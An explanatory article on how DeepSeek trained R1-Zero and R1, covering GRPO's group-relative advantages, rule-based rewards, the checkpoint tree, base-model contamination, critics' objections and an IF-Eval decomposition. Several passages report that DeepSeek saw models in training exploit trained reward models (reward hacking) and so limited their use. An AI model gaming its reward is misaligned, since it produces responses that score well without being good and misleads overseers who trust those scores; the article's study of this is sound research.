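# DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1: what pure outcome reinforcement learning does to a model's dispositions

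## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 were trained

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the large language models DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out long working, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. DeepSeek trained both from DeepSeek-V3-Base and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both. Neither is clearly stronger at competition mathematics. R1 scores about two points higher than R1-Zero on one American contest but about nine points lower on a Chinese one.

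The two models clearly differ in behaviour. R1-Zero sometimes switches between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and its reasoning is hard to read. DeepSeek's model card also lists "endless repetition" as a fault. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, and R1 also follows instructions better and ends with an answer laid out for a reader. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, but gave R1 several other kinds of training as well. The pair therefore looks like a natural experiment, in which R1-Zero's habits would show what reinforcement learning does to a model and any differences in R1 would come from the other training.

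People already interpret the two models' abilities in roughly this way. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero came to check its work and try alternative approaches without being shown how, and they credit reinforcement learning. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he found the evidence fairly clear that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". The pair gives less clear evidence about how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do, because R1's training had four stages, with two sets of example responses and three rewards that R1-Zero never had.

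### Terms

A disposition is how a model tends to behave across many prompts, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to write a whole solution in English but still tend to switch to Chinese halfway through.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token (a word or a fragment of one), and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, chiefly from web pages and e-books. Such a model continues documents and has no settled habit of answering questions. But in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code in the data had exposed the base model to a great deal of worked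 reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 is a different model, the chat assistant that DeepSeek had earlier made from the same base, and it later supplied part of R1's training data.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate responses chosen by the developer, making them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Outcome reinforcement learning rewards a response only for its final result, not for the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but gave it up because it is hard to define a step, hard to judge whether a step is right, and easy for the model to exploit the judge.

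### The algorithm

Both models went through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024 in earlier work on mathematics. It amounts to marking on a curve. For each question the current model writes a group of *G* responses, each response gets a reward *r*, and the algorithm converts the rewards into "advantages":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

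The advantage of a response is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second neural network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partial response how well it will turn out, and uses that prediction as the point of comparison. GRPO avoids the extra computation and memory by comparing responses within a group.

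DeepSeek used groups of 16 responses. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be 3.87 and each of the others would have −0.26, so a rare success on a hard question has more influence on the model than a routine one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

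The advantage applies to the whole response, which is important for dispositions. In a correct response from the example, the algebra that solved the problem, the false start before it, the choice of language and the phrasing all receive the same 1.73. Suppose that 2 of the 4 correct responses and 6 of the 12 wrong ones switch languages midway. The pushes on the habit cancel, since 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is zero, up to rounding. If 3 of the 4 correct responses switch instead, and the wrong ones stay the same, the net push is about +1.73, and training makes switching more common whether or not it helped to solve the problem. To a first approximation, then, outcome reinforcement learning acts on a habit in proportion to how strongly the habit correlates with correct answers, and habits that have no bearing on the answer change only through chance drift.

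The full quantity that training maximizes has two safeguards built around the advantage:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The ratio ρ compares the probability that the model in training gives to a response with the probability under the slightly older model that wrote it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek generated responses in batches of 8,192 and made 16 updates from each batch. Once ρ for a good response exceeds 1 + ε, the clip removes any further gain from making that response more likely. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, a loose limit that allows the ratio to reach 11. They found that lower values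 cut off learning from many tokens, while higher values could make training unstable.

The last term penalizes moving away from a reference model. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001, which is small relative to advantages on the order of one.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek put every training question into one fixed template. The template presents a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant works through the problem before replying, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Guo and colleagues limited the template to this structure so that they could observe what the model would develop by itself. The earlier write-up of the two models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), notes that they did not, for example, require reflection or recommend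 a way of solving problems. But because the template casts the model as an assistant that thinks before answering, even R1-Zero did not have to discover that arrangement.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside its tags. If the format reward is also 1 or 0, a correct response without the tags scores 1, the same as a wrong answer with them. In the earlier group with 4 correct responses, if one of the four leaves out the tags, its advantage falls from 1.73 to −0.48. Once every response has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and cancels out of the formula, so only accuracy affects the advantage.

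Rules did all of the scoring. DeepSeek used no trained reward model on reasoning questions, because its researchers had seen such models fall victim to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds responses that score well without being good. That restricted the questions to ones a program can mark. In the supplement, DeepSeek's researchers list four kinds:

- **Mathematics**, about 26,000 questions, from regional contests to international olympiads. A program compares the final number, expression or equation with a reference answer. Proofs are absent, because their correctness is hard to check automatically.
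- **Code**, about 17,000 problems in the style of programming contests, which a program marks by running hidden test cases, along with some 8,000 bugs to fix from real software projects.
- **STEM**, about 22,000 multiple-choice questions with four to eight options, nearly half of them chemistry and most of the rest biology and physics.
- **Logic**, about 15,000 puzzles, among them brain teasers, ciphers and problems of the "who owns the zebra" sort.

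All the training questions were in Chinese or English. None asked for an essay, required tact, or involved deciding whether to help with a dangerous request. R1-Zero's behavior on such prompts therefore carried over from the base model or from learning to answer exam-style questions.

The run lasted 10,400 steps. In each step, the model trained on 32 questions with 16 responses to each. DeepSeek sampled the responses at a temperature of 1, which means it drew words at the model's own probabilities. It limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that, and both accuracy and response length jumped when the limit rose. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's average score climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled many answers to each question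 and took the most common one.

The reported figures for the size of R1-Zero's training data are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues say that the 10,400 training steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. At 32 questions per step, that is about 333,000 questions drawn from a pool of about 208,000, but the four types of question listed in the supplement total roughly 80,000. The list is therefore a better guide to the types of question R1-Zero saw than to how many there were.

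DeepSeek's handling of the reference model mattered more for R1-Zero's dispositions. Developers commonly keep the reference fixed at the model they started from, so that the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or 25 times during the run. After the first 400 steps, the penalty measured distance from a recent version of R1-Zero rather than from V3-Base. The researchers explain in the supplement that a model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping training stable. Because the penalty limited how fast R1-Zero changed but not how far it could move in total, it isn't evidence that R1-Zero still resembles V3-Base. Measurement is needed to determine how far the model moved and which habits changed.

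### R1

R1's training had four stages, two of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek saved checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) after each of the first three stages and named them Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The fourth stage produced R1.

**Cold start (V3-Base to Dev1).** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought. To make most of this data, the researchers gathered varied reasoning prompts, sampled several R1-Zero responses to each, kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. For very simple sums, they had DeepSeek-V3 write short responses instead. The January *DeepSeek-R1* write-up gives the purpose as avoiding an unstable early phase when reinforcement learning starts from a raw base model. The later supplement instead describes the motive as "primarily product-driven",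 because users like working that reads like a person thinking aloud. Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset.

**Reasoning reinforcement learning (Dev1 to Dev2).** DeepSeek then ran GRPO on Dev1 with nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero: the same learning rate, 16 responses per question, the same light KL penalty and a new reference model every 400 steps. The response limit stayed at 32,768 tokens. The only change to the reward was an added term for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The AIME score rose to 74.0%.

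Guo and colleagues give no step count for this stage, which makes it hard to compare amounts of reinforcement learning. According to the January account, the stage ran until performance on reasoning tasks converged. The total computing time gives an upper limit. R1-Zero trained on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 trained on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours across all its stages. R1 therefore had less than half of R1-Zero's training time, though it also began from examples that R1-Zero's longer run had made possible.

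**Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples (to Dev3).** DeepSeek used Dev2 mainly to generate training data. It collected a large set of reasoning prompts, sampled several responses to each from Dev2, and kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling). For new prompts whose answers no simple rule could check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. The researchers also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They therefore selected the examples for style as well as correctness, whereas the rewards in R1-Zero's training did not depend on style, apart from the tags.

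DeepSeek added about 200,000 other samples to these roughly 600,000 reasoning samples. They covered writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself, and some software engineering. Some came directly from DeepSeek-V3's training data. For some of the tasks, DeepSeek-V3 also generated a chain of thought, which human annotators checked. Prompts like "hello" had no chain of thought. The supplement breaks the collection down as follows.

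| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| STEM | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 5.9% |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the published counts and averages. General conversation makes up more than a fifth of the samples but only about 6% of the text, because a worked solution in mathematics or code is four or five times as long as an ordinary reply. Nearly all the samples have just one question and one response, and the researchers warn that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

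DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again, instead of continuing from Dev2, making two or three passes through this collection. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME.

**Reinforcement learning for all purposes (Dev3 to R1).** The last stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's rule-based rewards for reasoning questions and also kept the language consistency reward. It lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 because higher values at this stage produced incoherent text. It added general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400 steps. The preference rewards were scores from two trained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek limited this training to 400 steps because longer training against such models led to reward hacking, which was also why it had avoided trained reward models for reasoning.

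If the batch size carried over from the earlier stage, the 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, some of them still mathematics and code, compared with about 333,000 for R1-Zero. Yet Guo and colleagues report that the last stage as a whole brought only small gains in mathematics and code, and that it mainly improved general instruction-following and results on benchmarks of user preference. R1 finished at 79.8% on AIME, within two points of R1-Zero. The gap was much wider on Codeforces, a programming competition site, where R1 reached a rating of 2,029 and R1-Zero 1,444.

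### Two versions of the paper, and the public weights

DeepSeek described this training in a January 2025 preprint and in a peer-reviewed paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American, the DeepSeek team responded to the referees by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the models' safety. The benchmark scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 come from the *Nature* paper, and without them we could say very little about what each stage changed.

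Some results changed too. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 was 71.0% in January and 77.9% in September. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 73.3% to 75.8%. R1-Zero's scores on three other mathematics and programming benchmarks stayed the same, as did R1's scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond. In the January figures, R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME by 8.8 points, which suggested that the additional training stages had improved mathematical ability considerably. In the September figures, R1 leads by only 1.9 points on AIME, and R1-Zero leads by 4.3 on GPQA Diamond. Commentary based on the preprint will therefore tend to make R1-Zero look like the weaker reasoner and confuse a difference in behaviour with a difference in skill. The difference in skill is small in mathematics and favours R1-Zero in graduate-level science.

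DeepSeek published the weights of both R1-Zero and R1, and its release note puts R1 under the permissive MIT licence. It also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 samples. The intermediate models, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, are not on the list of released weights. Outside researchers can therefore run new behavioural tests on R1-Zero and R1, but for the intermediate models they have only the results of the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to run.

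## Which comparisons isolate reinforcement learning

The names suggest that R1 is R1-Zero with further training, but R1 does not descend from R1-Zero at all. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* preprint gives the settings for R1's two fine-tuning stages, and both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The checkpoints therefore form a tree:

```
DeepSeek-V3-Base --+-- R1-Zero
                   |
                   +-- Dev1 ---- Dev2
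                   |
                   +-- Dev3 ---- R1
```

R1-Zero and Dev2 influenced R1 only through the fine-tuning data they helped make. The released R1 weights went through 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, about a sixth of R1-Zero's 10,400.

Reinforcement learning may have shaped much of R1's behaviour indirectly, because a model that learns to imitate another model's responses picks up the habits in them, including any that reinforcement learning put there. Dev3 had no reinforcement learning on its own weights, yet its 78.1% on AIME matches R1-Zero's 77.9%. Imitation was also effective in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 72.6% on AIME when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the 800,000 samples and 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

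DeepSeek lists its stage-by-stage results in a row, from R1-Zero through Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 to R1, but not every model was trained from the one before it. Dev2 was trained from Dev1, and the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0% while the language consistency reward was in force. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a set of reading notes on a personal blog, correctly describes the restart from the base model but still treats Dev2's score as a drop from R1-Zero's, and suggests that the reward weakened the model's reasoning. The reward may still have hurt reasoning, but comparing Dev2 with R1-Zero can't show whether it did. DeepSeek's researchers also compare models across branches when they credit Dev3's gains over Dev2 in chat and code editing to the non-reasoning and software engineering data. That is plausible, but Dev3 also lacks the reinforcement learning that Dev2 had.

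### What each comparison can identify

| Comparison | What DeepSeek did in between | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base to R1-Zero | 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning with accuracy and format rewards | Outcome reinforcement learning from a base model |
| V3-Base to Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand edited chains of thought | The cold-start data |
| Dev1 to Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with a language consistency reward added | Outcome reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned start, mixed with the language reward |
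| V3-Base to Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | Imitation, including imitation of a model trained by reinforcement learning |
| Dev3 to R1 | 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with preference rewards in the last 400 | Rule-based, language and preference rewards together |
| R1-Zero against R1 | Everything on two separate branches | No single cause |

The comparison between V3-Base and R1-Zero isolates reinforcement learning best, because the model imitated no example responses between the two and no trained reward model scored it. It still measures reinforcement learning as DeepSeek ran it, with particular questions, a particular prompt and a particular algorithm. For instance, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that, among wrong answers, GRPO's formula favours longer ones. A habit caused by such a feature of the algorithm would look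 like an effect of reinforcement learning in general.

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 gives a second estimate of the effect of outcome reinforcement learning. If a habit becomes more common in both runs, the raw base model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Disagreement between the runs is harder to interpret. If a habit grew in R1-Zero but not between Dev1 and Dev2, it might already have been at full strength in the cold-start data, the language reward might have held it down, or the Dev2 run might have been too short. This step can't be used to estimate the effect of outcome reinforcement learning on language mixing, because the language reward acts directly on that habit.

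The training run from Dev3 to R1 added preference rewards at step 1,300, but none of the named checkpoints comes from that step. The published scores therefore can't separate the effect of the first 1,300 steps, which were mostly exam-style training, from the effect of the last 400, which included a reward for pleasing users.

For any habit, let *D* be the rate at which a model shows it on a fixed set of prompts. The gap between R1 and R1-Zero then breaks down as follows:

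$$D(\text{R1})-D(\text{Zero})=\big[D(\text{Dev3})-D(\text{Base})\big]+\big[D(\text{R1})-D(\text{Dev3})\big]-\big[D(\text{Zero})-D(\text{Base})\big]$$

The equation holds for any measure because the Dev3 and base terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket corresponds to a step that DeepSeek carried out. The first is fine-tuning, the second is R1's final reinforcement learning, and the subtracted one is R1-Zero's whole run.

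Suppose, as an invented example, that R1-Zero restates the question before solving it in 30% of responses and R1 does so in 10%. This 20-point gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces the habit and R1's other training removes it, because different training effects could leave the same gap. If V3-Base's rate is also 30% and Dev3's is 10%, reinforcement learning didn't change the rate on either branch, and fine-tuning caused the whole drop. If V3-Base's rate is instead 5% and Dev3's is 25%, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added 25 points, fine-tuning transferred most of the habit to Dev3, and R1's final stage removed 15 points.

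The identity adds up effects on different models, and the same training may affect each model differently. For example, if a model already shows a habit 90% of the time, reinforcement learning can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points. So the effect on V3-Base may not predict what another 10,000 steps would have done to Dev3.

Researchers outside DeepSeek can measure the effect of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and the total change from V3-Base to R1, because the weights of R1-Zero and R1 are public and Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base on their own hardware. To split that total between fine-tuning and the final reinforcement learning, they would need Dev3. The closest public substitutes are DeepSeek's six smaller fine-tuned models, which had no reinforcement learning. Researchers can use them to see which habits the 800,000 samples teach, although these models started from Qwen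 and Llama models with habits of their own.

### How pure the "pure" run was

DeepSeek's researchers describe R1-Zero's training as pure reinforcement learning. The format reward is a small exception, because it rewarded the model for putting reasoning in a marked section whether or not that reasoning helped. The prompt template is another exception, and it may matter more. Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base 500 competition-style mathematics questions and found that it often continued the text instead of answering, but answered more often when R1-Zero's template was placed around the question. The prompt alone therefore produced some of what looks like a trained habit of answering, before reinforcement learning began.

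The more serious doubts concern what V3-Base had already learned. Its training data included OpenAI answers and worked reasoning, though Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text, even in the final "cooldown" phase of pretraining. They think the worked reasoning let V3-Base produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could select from and improve.

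*DeepSeek-R1* gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. If the cutoff is accurate, the OpenAI answers in the training data came from ordinary chat models, which seldom backtrack or try a different approach. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek found that GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per response and R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens. Leaked chat answers could well have taught V3-Base to sound like an assistant, lay out steps neatly or decline some requests, but they are a poor explanation for chains of thought that run to thousands of tokens. However, V3-Base was also trained on many web forum pages where people change their minds in writing as they work through problems.

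Science News adds that V3-Base had received conventional supervised training, which would mean that developers had already chosen some of its responses. The article seems to confuse V3-Base with the chat assistant DeepSeek-V3, which Guo and colleagues distinguish from the base model. The test by Liu and colleagues supports this distinction. Of the six models they examined, V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question, and they call it "a nearly pure base model".

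Contamination of the base model largely drops out of the difference between *D*(Base) and *D*(Zero). V3-Base learned whatever it learned from OpenAI's answers before R1-Zero's training began, so the influence is present in both. Someone who looked at R1-Zero alone could wrongly attribute that influence to reinforcement learning. The contamination also limits how far the result generalizes, because the same rewards might have produced other habits from a base model with less worked reasoning in its data.

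### The accusation of copying, and DeepSeek's control

A stronger accusation was that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Media reports in January 2025 said that researchers at OpenAI suspected this. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the Nature paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replications made copying an unnecessary explanation.

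DeepSeek also ran an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The starting model therefore could not have learned to reason from o1's outputs. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for about 10,000 updates. The resulting model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the base model's release, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version.

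This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve mathematical reasoning without leaked text from o1. It does little to rule out an effect from older chat models' text, which was on the web well before August 2024. DeepSeek's researchers chose this model to ensure it had seen no "reasoning trajectory data", yet they say that V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The two statements are consistent only if the first refers to long reasoning chains like o1's and the second to ordinary worked solutions. The control therefore excludes the long chains but not the ordinary solutions.

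The control is even weaker for dispositions, because DeepSeek reports only contest scores for it. Counting language switches or self-corrections before and after training would have shown whether R1-Zero's habits also develop in a model that could not have learned from o1. DeepSeek also uses the instruction-tuned version as the baseline, but the relevant baseline here is the base model before reinforcement learning.

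Another DeepSeek result shows that much depends on the starting model. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model failed to improve meaningfully on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that a base model needs enough capacity. But Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, and it is no larger than the smaller of those two models, so pretraining content probably matters as well as size.

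### The critics' case

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, told Science News that the method needs a model that already guesses well. According to him, training takes a correct answer that was among the model's likely guesses and makes it the most likely one.

The arithmetic bears him out. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct answer is

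$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, R1-Zero's average on AIME at the start of training, a group of 16 sampled answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. That chance falls to 15% if the model solves the question 1% of the time, and to under 2% at 0.1%. A model with success rates that low would learn nothing from most of its groups.

Training can also reinforce only the habits that the model happens to produce, but even a rare habit can come up often enough to be reinforced. At 512 responses per step, R1-Zero's run sampled about 5.3 million responses. A habit that V3-Base showed once in 10,000 responses would have appeared around 500 times even if it had never become more common, and training could have built on it if it went with correct answers. A reader could go through thousands of V3-Base's responses without seeing such a habit. So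 even if the base model could already show a habit, reinforcement learning may have made it hundreds of times more frequent, and a disposition depends on that frequency.

Kambhampati also objects to the idea that R1-Zero learned how to reason. The reward applies to dead ends too, so he thinks people who train on outcomes alone "delude" themselves if they believe the model learned something about the process. He doubts that the chain of thought matches a step-by-step solution inside the model or gives users any real insight into one. He adds that researchers can't use a fixed benchmark to tell reasoning from memory.

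DeepSeek has partly addressed the concern that its models memorized test answers. Its researchers removed pretraining text that shared any run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million documents in mathematics alone. They concede that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 contest, so memorized answers can't account for much of its score. That check covers R1 but not R1-Zero. Kambhampati objects to what people infer from the chain of thought. Researchers can still count how often a model writes "let me check that", and ask whether reinforcement learning raised the count, without deciding whether the model actually checked anything.

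Another critic, a researcher in AI governance, objects to how little the Nature paper discloses about its training data. The researcher's post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, summarizes a commentary published in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. According to the commentary, the main text covers the training data in one sentence, and the supplement gives the number of mathematics and coding problems but not where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it or what biases it has. The commentary also discusses copyright and accountability, which have no bearing on R1-Zero's habits, but the complaint about sources does bear on them. DeepSeek describes the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's data as "significant" in number and the mathematics and code as "substantial", and nobody outside the company can turn those words into quantities. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* also announces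 a public release of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but has "xxx" in place of the address.

A simpler objection to the word "pure" is that people apply it to the wrong model. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)* points out that R1 had a large amount of supervised fine-tuning and is at most a hybrid. This is right, and DeepSeek invited the criticism by writing about "pure RL methods like DeepSeek-R1" in its conclusion. Elsewhere, its researchers call both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning indispensable to R1. The label fits R1-Zero if it means that DeepSeek showed the model no example responses after pretraining, but it doesn't mean that R1-Zero started without human or AI examples of reasoning.

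### One run

DeepSeek trained one R1-Zero. Some of its habits would probably have been different with another random seed, but we can't tell which ones from a single run. The uncertainty is greatest for habits that have little effect on correctness, because the reward barely constrains them. If R1-Zero prefers one of two equally good phrasings, the reason may only be that it happened to sample certain responses early in training.

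DeepSeek marks differences in its results that pass a t-test at p < 0.01. Each column comes from only one trained model, so the test can cover only variation between questions or between sampled responses. It can show that this R1-Zero differs from this R1, but not that another run of the same recipe would differ in the same way.

DeepSeek puts R1-Zero's training at 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, so a large laboratory could have afforded five more runs for about a million dollars. Without repeat runs, the best evidence comes from the step between Dev1 and Dev2 and from similar training on other base models. Both differ from R1-Zero in training recipe as well as random seed. A habit that appears in all of these runs is fairly safe to credit to outcome reinforcement learning, but one that appears only in R1-Zero could be due to chance.

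### A base model that does not answer

Measuring *D*(Base) is harder than measuring the same habit in R1-Zero or R1. For example, if V3-Base is given only a dangerous request, it may continue with a second request, as if completing a list, or with a forum thread in which several people reply. Neither counts as refusing or helping, so the measured refusal rate would be low only because the model was not responding as an assistant.

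A template makes the model answer more often, but then the measurement depends on the template. Liu and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a later Qwen model, which averaged 38.2% across five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. Someone who used only R1-Zero's template would conclude that this base model could do no mathematics and that reinforcement learning had taught it everything. V3-Base responds well to the template, so its case is less extreme, but its habits may still shift with the wording of the prompt.

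The usual alternative for a base model is few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples before the question. The model tends to copy the style and language of those examples, which distorts the habits under study. Few-shot prompts also put R1 at a disadvantage, because DeepSeek found that they consistently lower its performance. There may be no single prompt that suits both the base model and R1.

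The most defensible comparison probably uses R1-Zero's template for both V3-Base and R1-Zero, counts habits only in responses that answer the question, and reports how many responses do not. It is still biased, because the responses in which V3-Base behaves like an assistant are probably the ones that draw most on assistant-like web text, including the leaked OpenAI answers. They may therefore make the base model look more like a trained chatbot than it usually is. An early checkpoint of R1-Zero, from just after it began to answer reliably, would be a better baseline for many habits. DeepSeek plotted a few measures during the run, but its list of released weights includes no intermediate checkpoint.

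DeepSeek's comparison of V3-Base with the later models has 21 rows of results, but V3-Base has scores in only eight. It has none for mathematics, coding or the two benchmarks of user preference. IF-Eval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions about its form, is the only test of behaviour with published scores for all four models in the identity (V3-Base, R1-Zero, Dev3 and R1).

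## Instruction following and the quality of answers

DeepSeek published an IF-Eval score for every checkpoint from V3-Base to R1, so instruction following has the fullest record of any behaviour covered here. V3-Base scored 58.6%, R1-Zero 46.6% and R1 83.3%. From these scores alone, reinforcement learning appears to have made the model worse at following instructions, and R1's other training appears to have reversed the decline.

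Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed the benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* so that a program could mark responses without human or AI judges. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types. A prompt may ask for a response with no commas, with at least 400 words, with an exact number of bullet points, or entirely in JSON, a data format. DeepSeek reports "prompt-level strict" accuracy, the share of prompts on which the response meets every instruction exactly as written. Under this rule, a model with an 85% chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, would pass about 72% of prompts with two instructions and 61% of those with three.

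The strict rule also penalizes stray text. If a prompt asks for an email ending in a set postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, a simple text match fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, which repeats the check after removing bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line. DeepSeek reports only the strict score. Neither score measures the quality of the response, so a dull or false summary passes if it has the right number of sentences.

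Two other benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, measure the quality of answers. In both, an AI judge compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score reflects how often the model wins. DeepSeek used GPT-4-Turbo-1106 as the judge for both. AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly easy, such as a request for famous actors who started on Broadway, and its "length-controlled" win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. ArenaHard's prompts are harder, and many are about coding and mathematics. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

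| Benchmark | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 58.6 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | none | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| ArenaHard | none | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |

### Splitting the gap on IF-Eval

Applied to IF-Eval, the identity for the gap between R1 and R1-Zero gives:

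$$\underbrace{83.3-46.6}_{36.7}=\underbrace{(78.1-58.6)}_{\text{fine-tuning: }19.5}+\underbrace{(83.3-78.1)}_{\text{last stage: }5.2}-\underbrace{(46.6-58.6)}_{\text{R1-Zero's run: }-12.0}$$

Based on these figures, about a third of the gap comes from a drop during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Just over half comes from fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, and about a seventh comes from R1's last stage.

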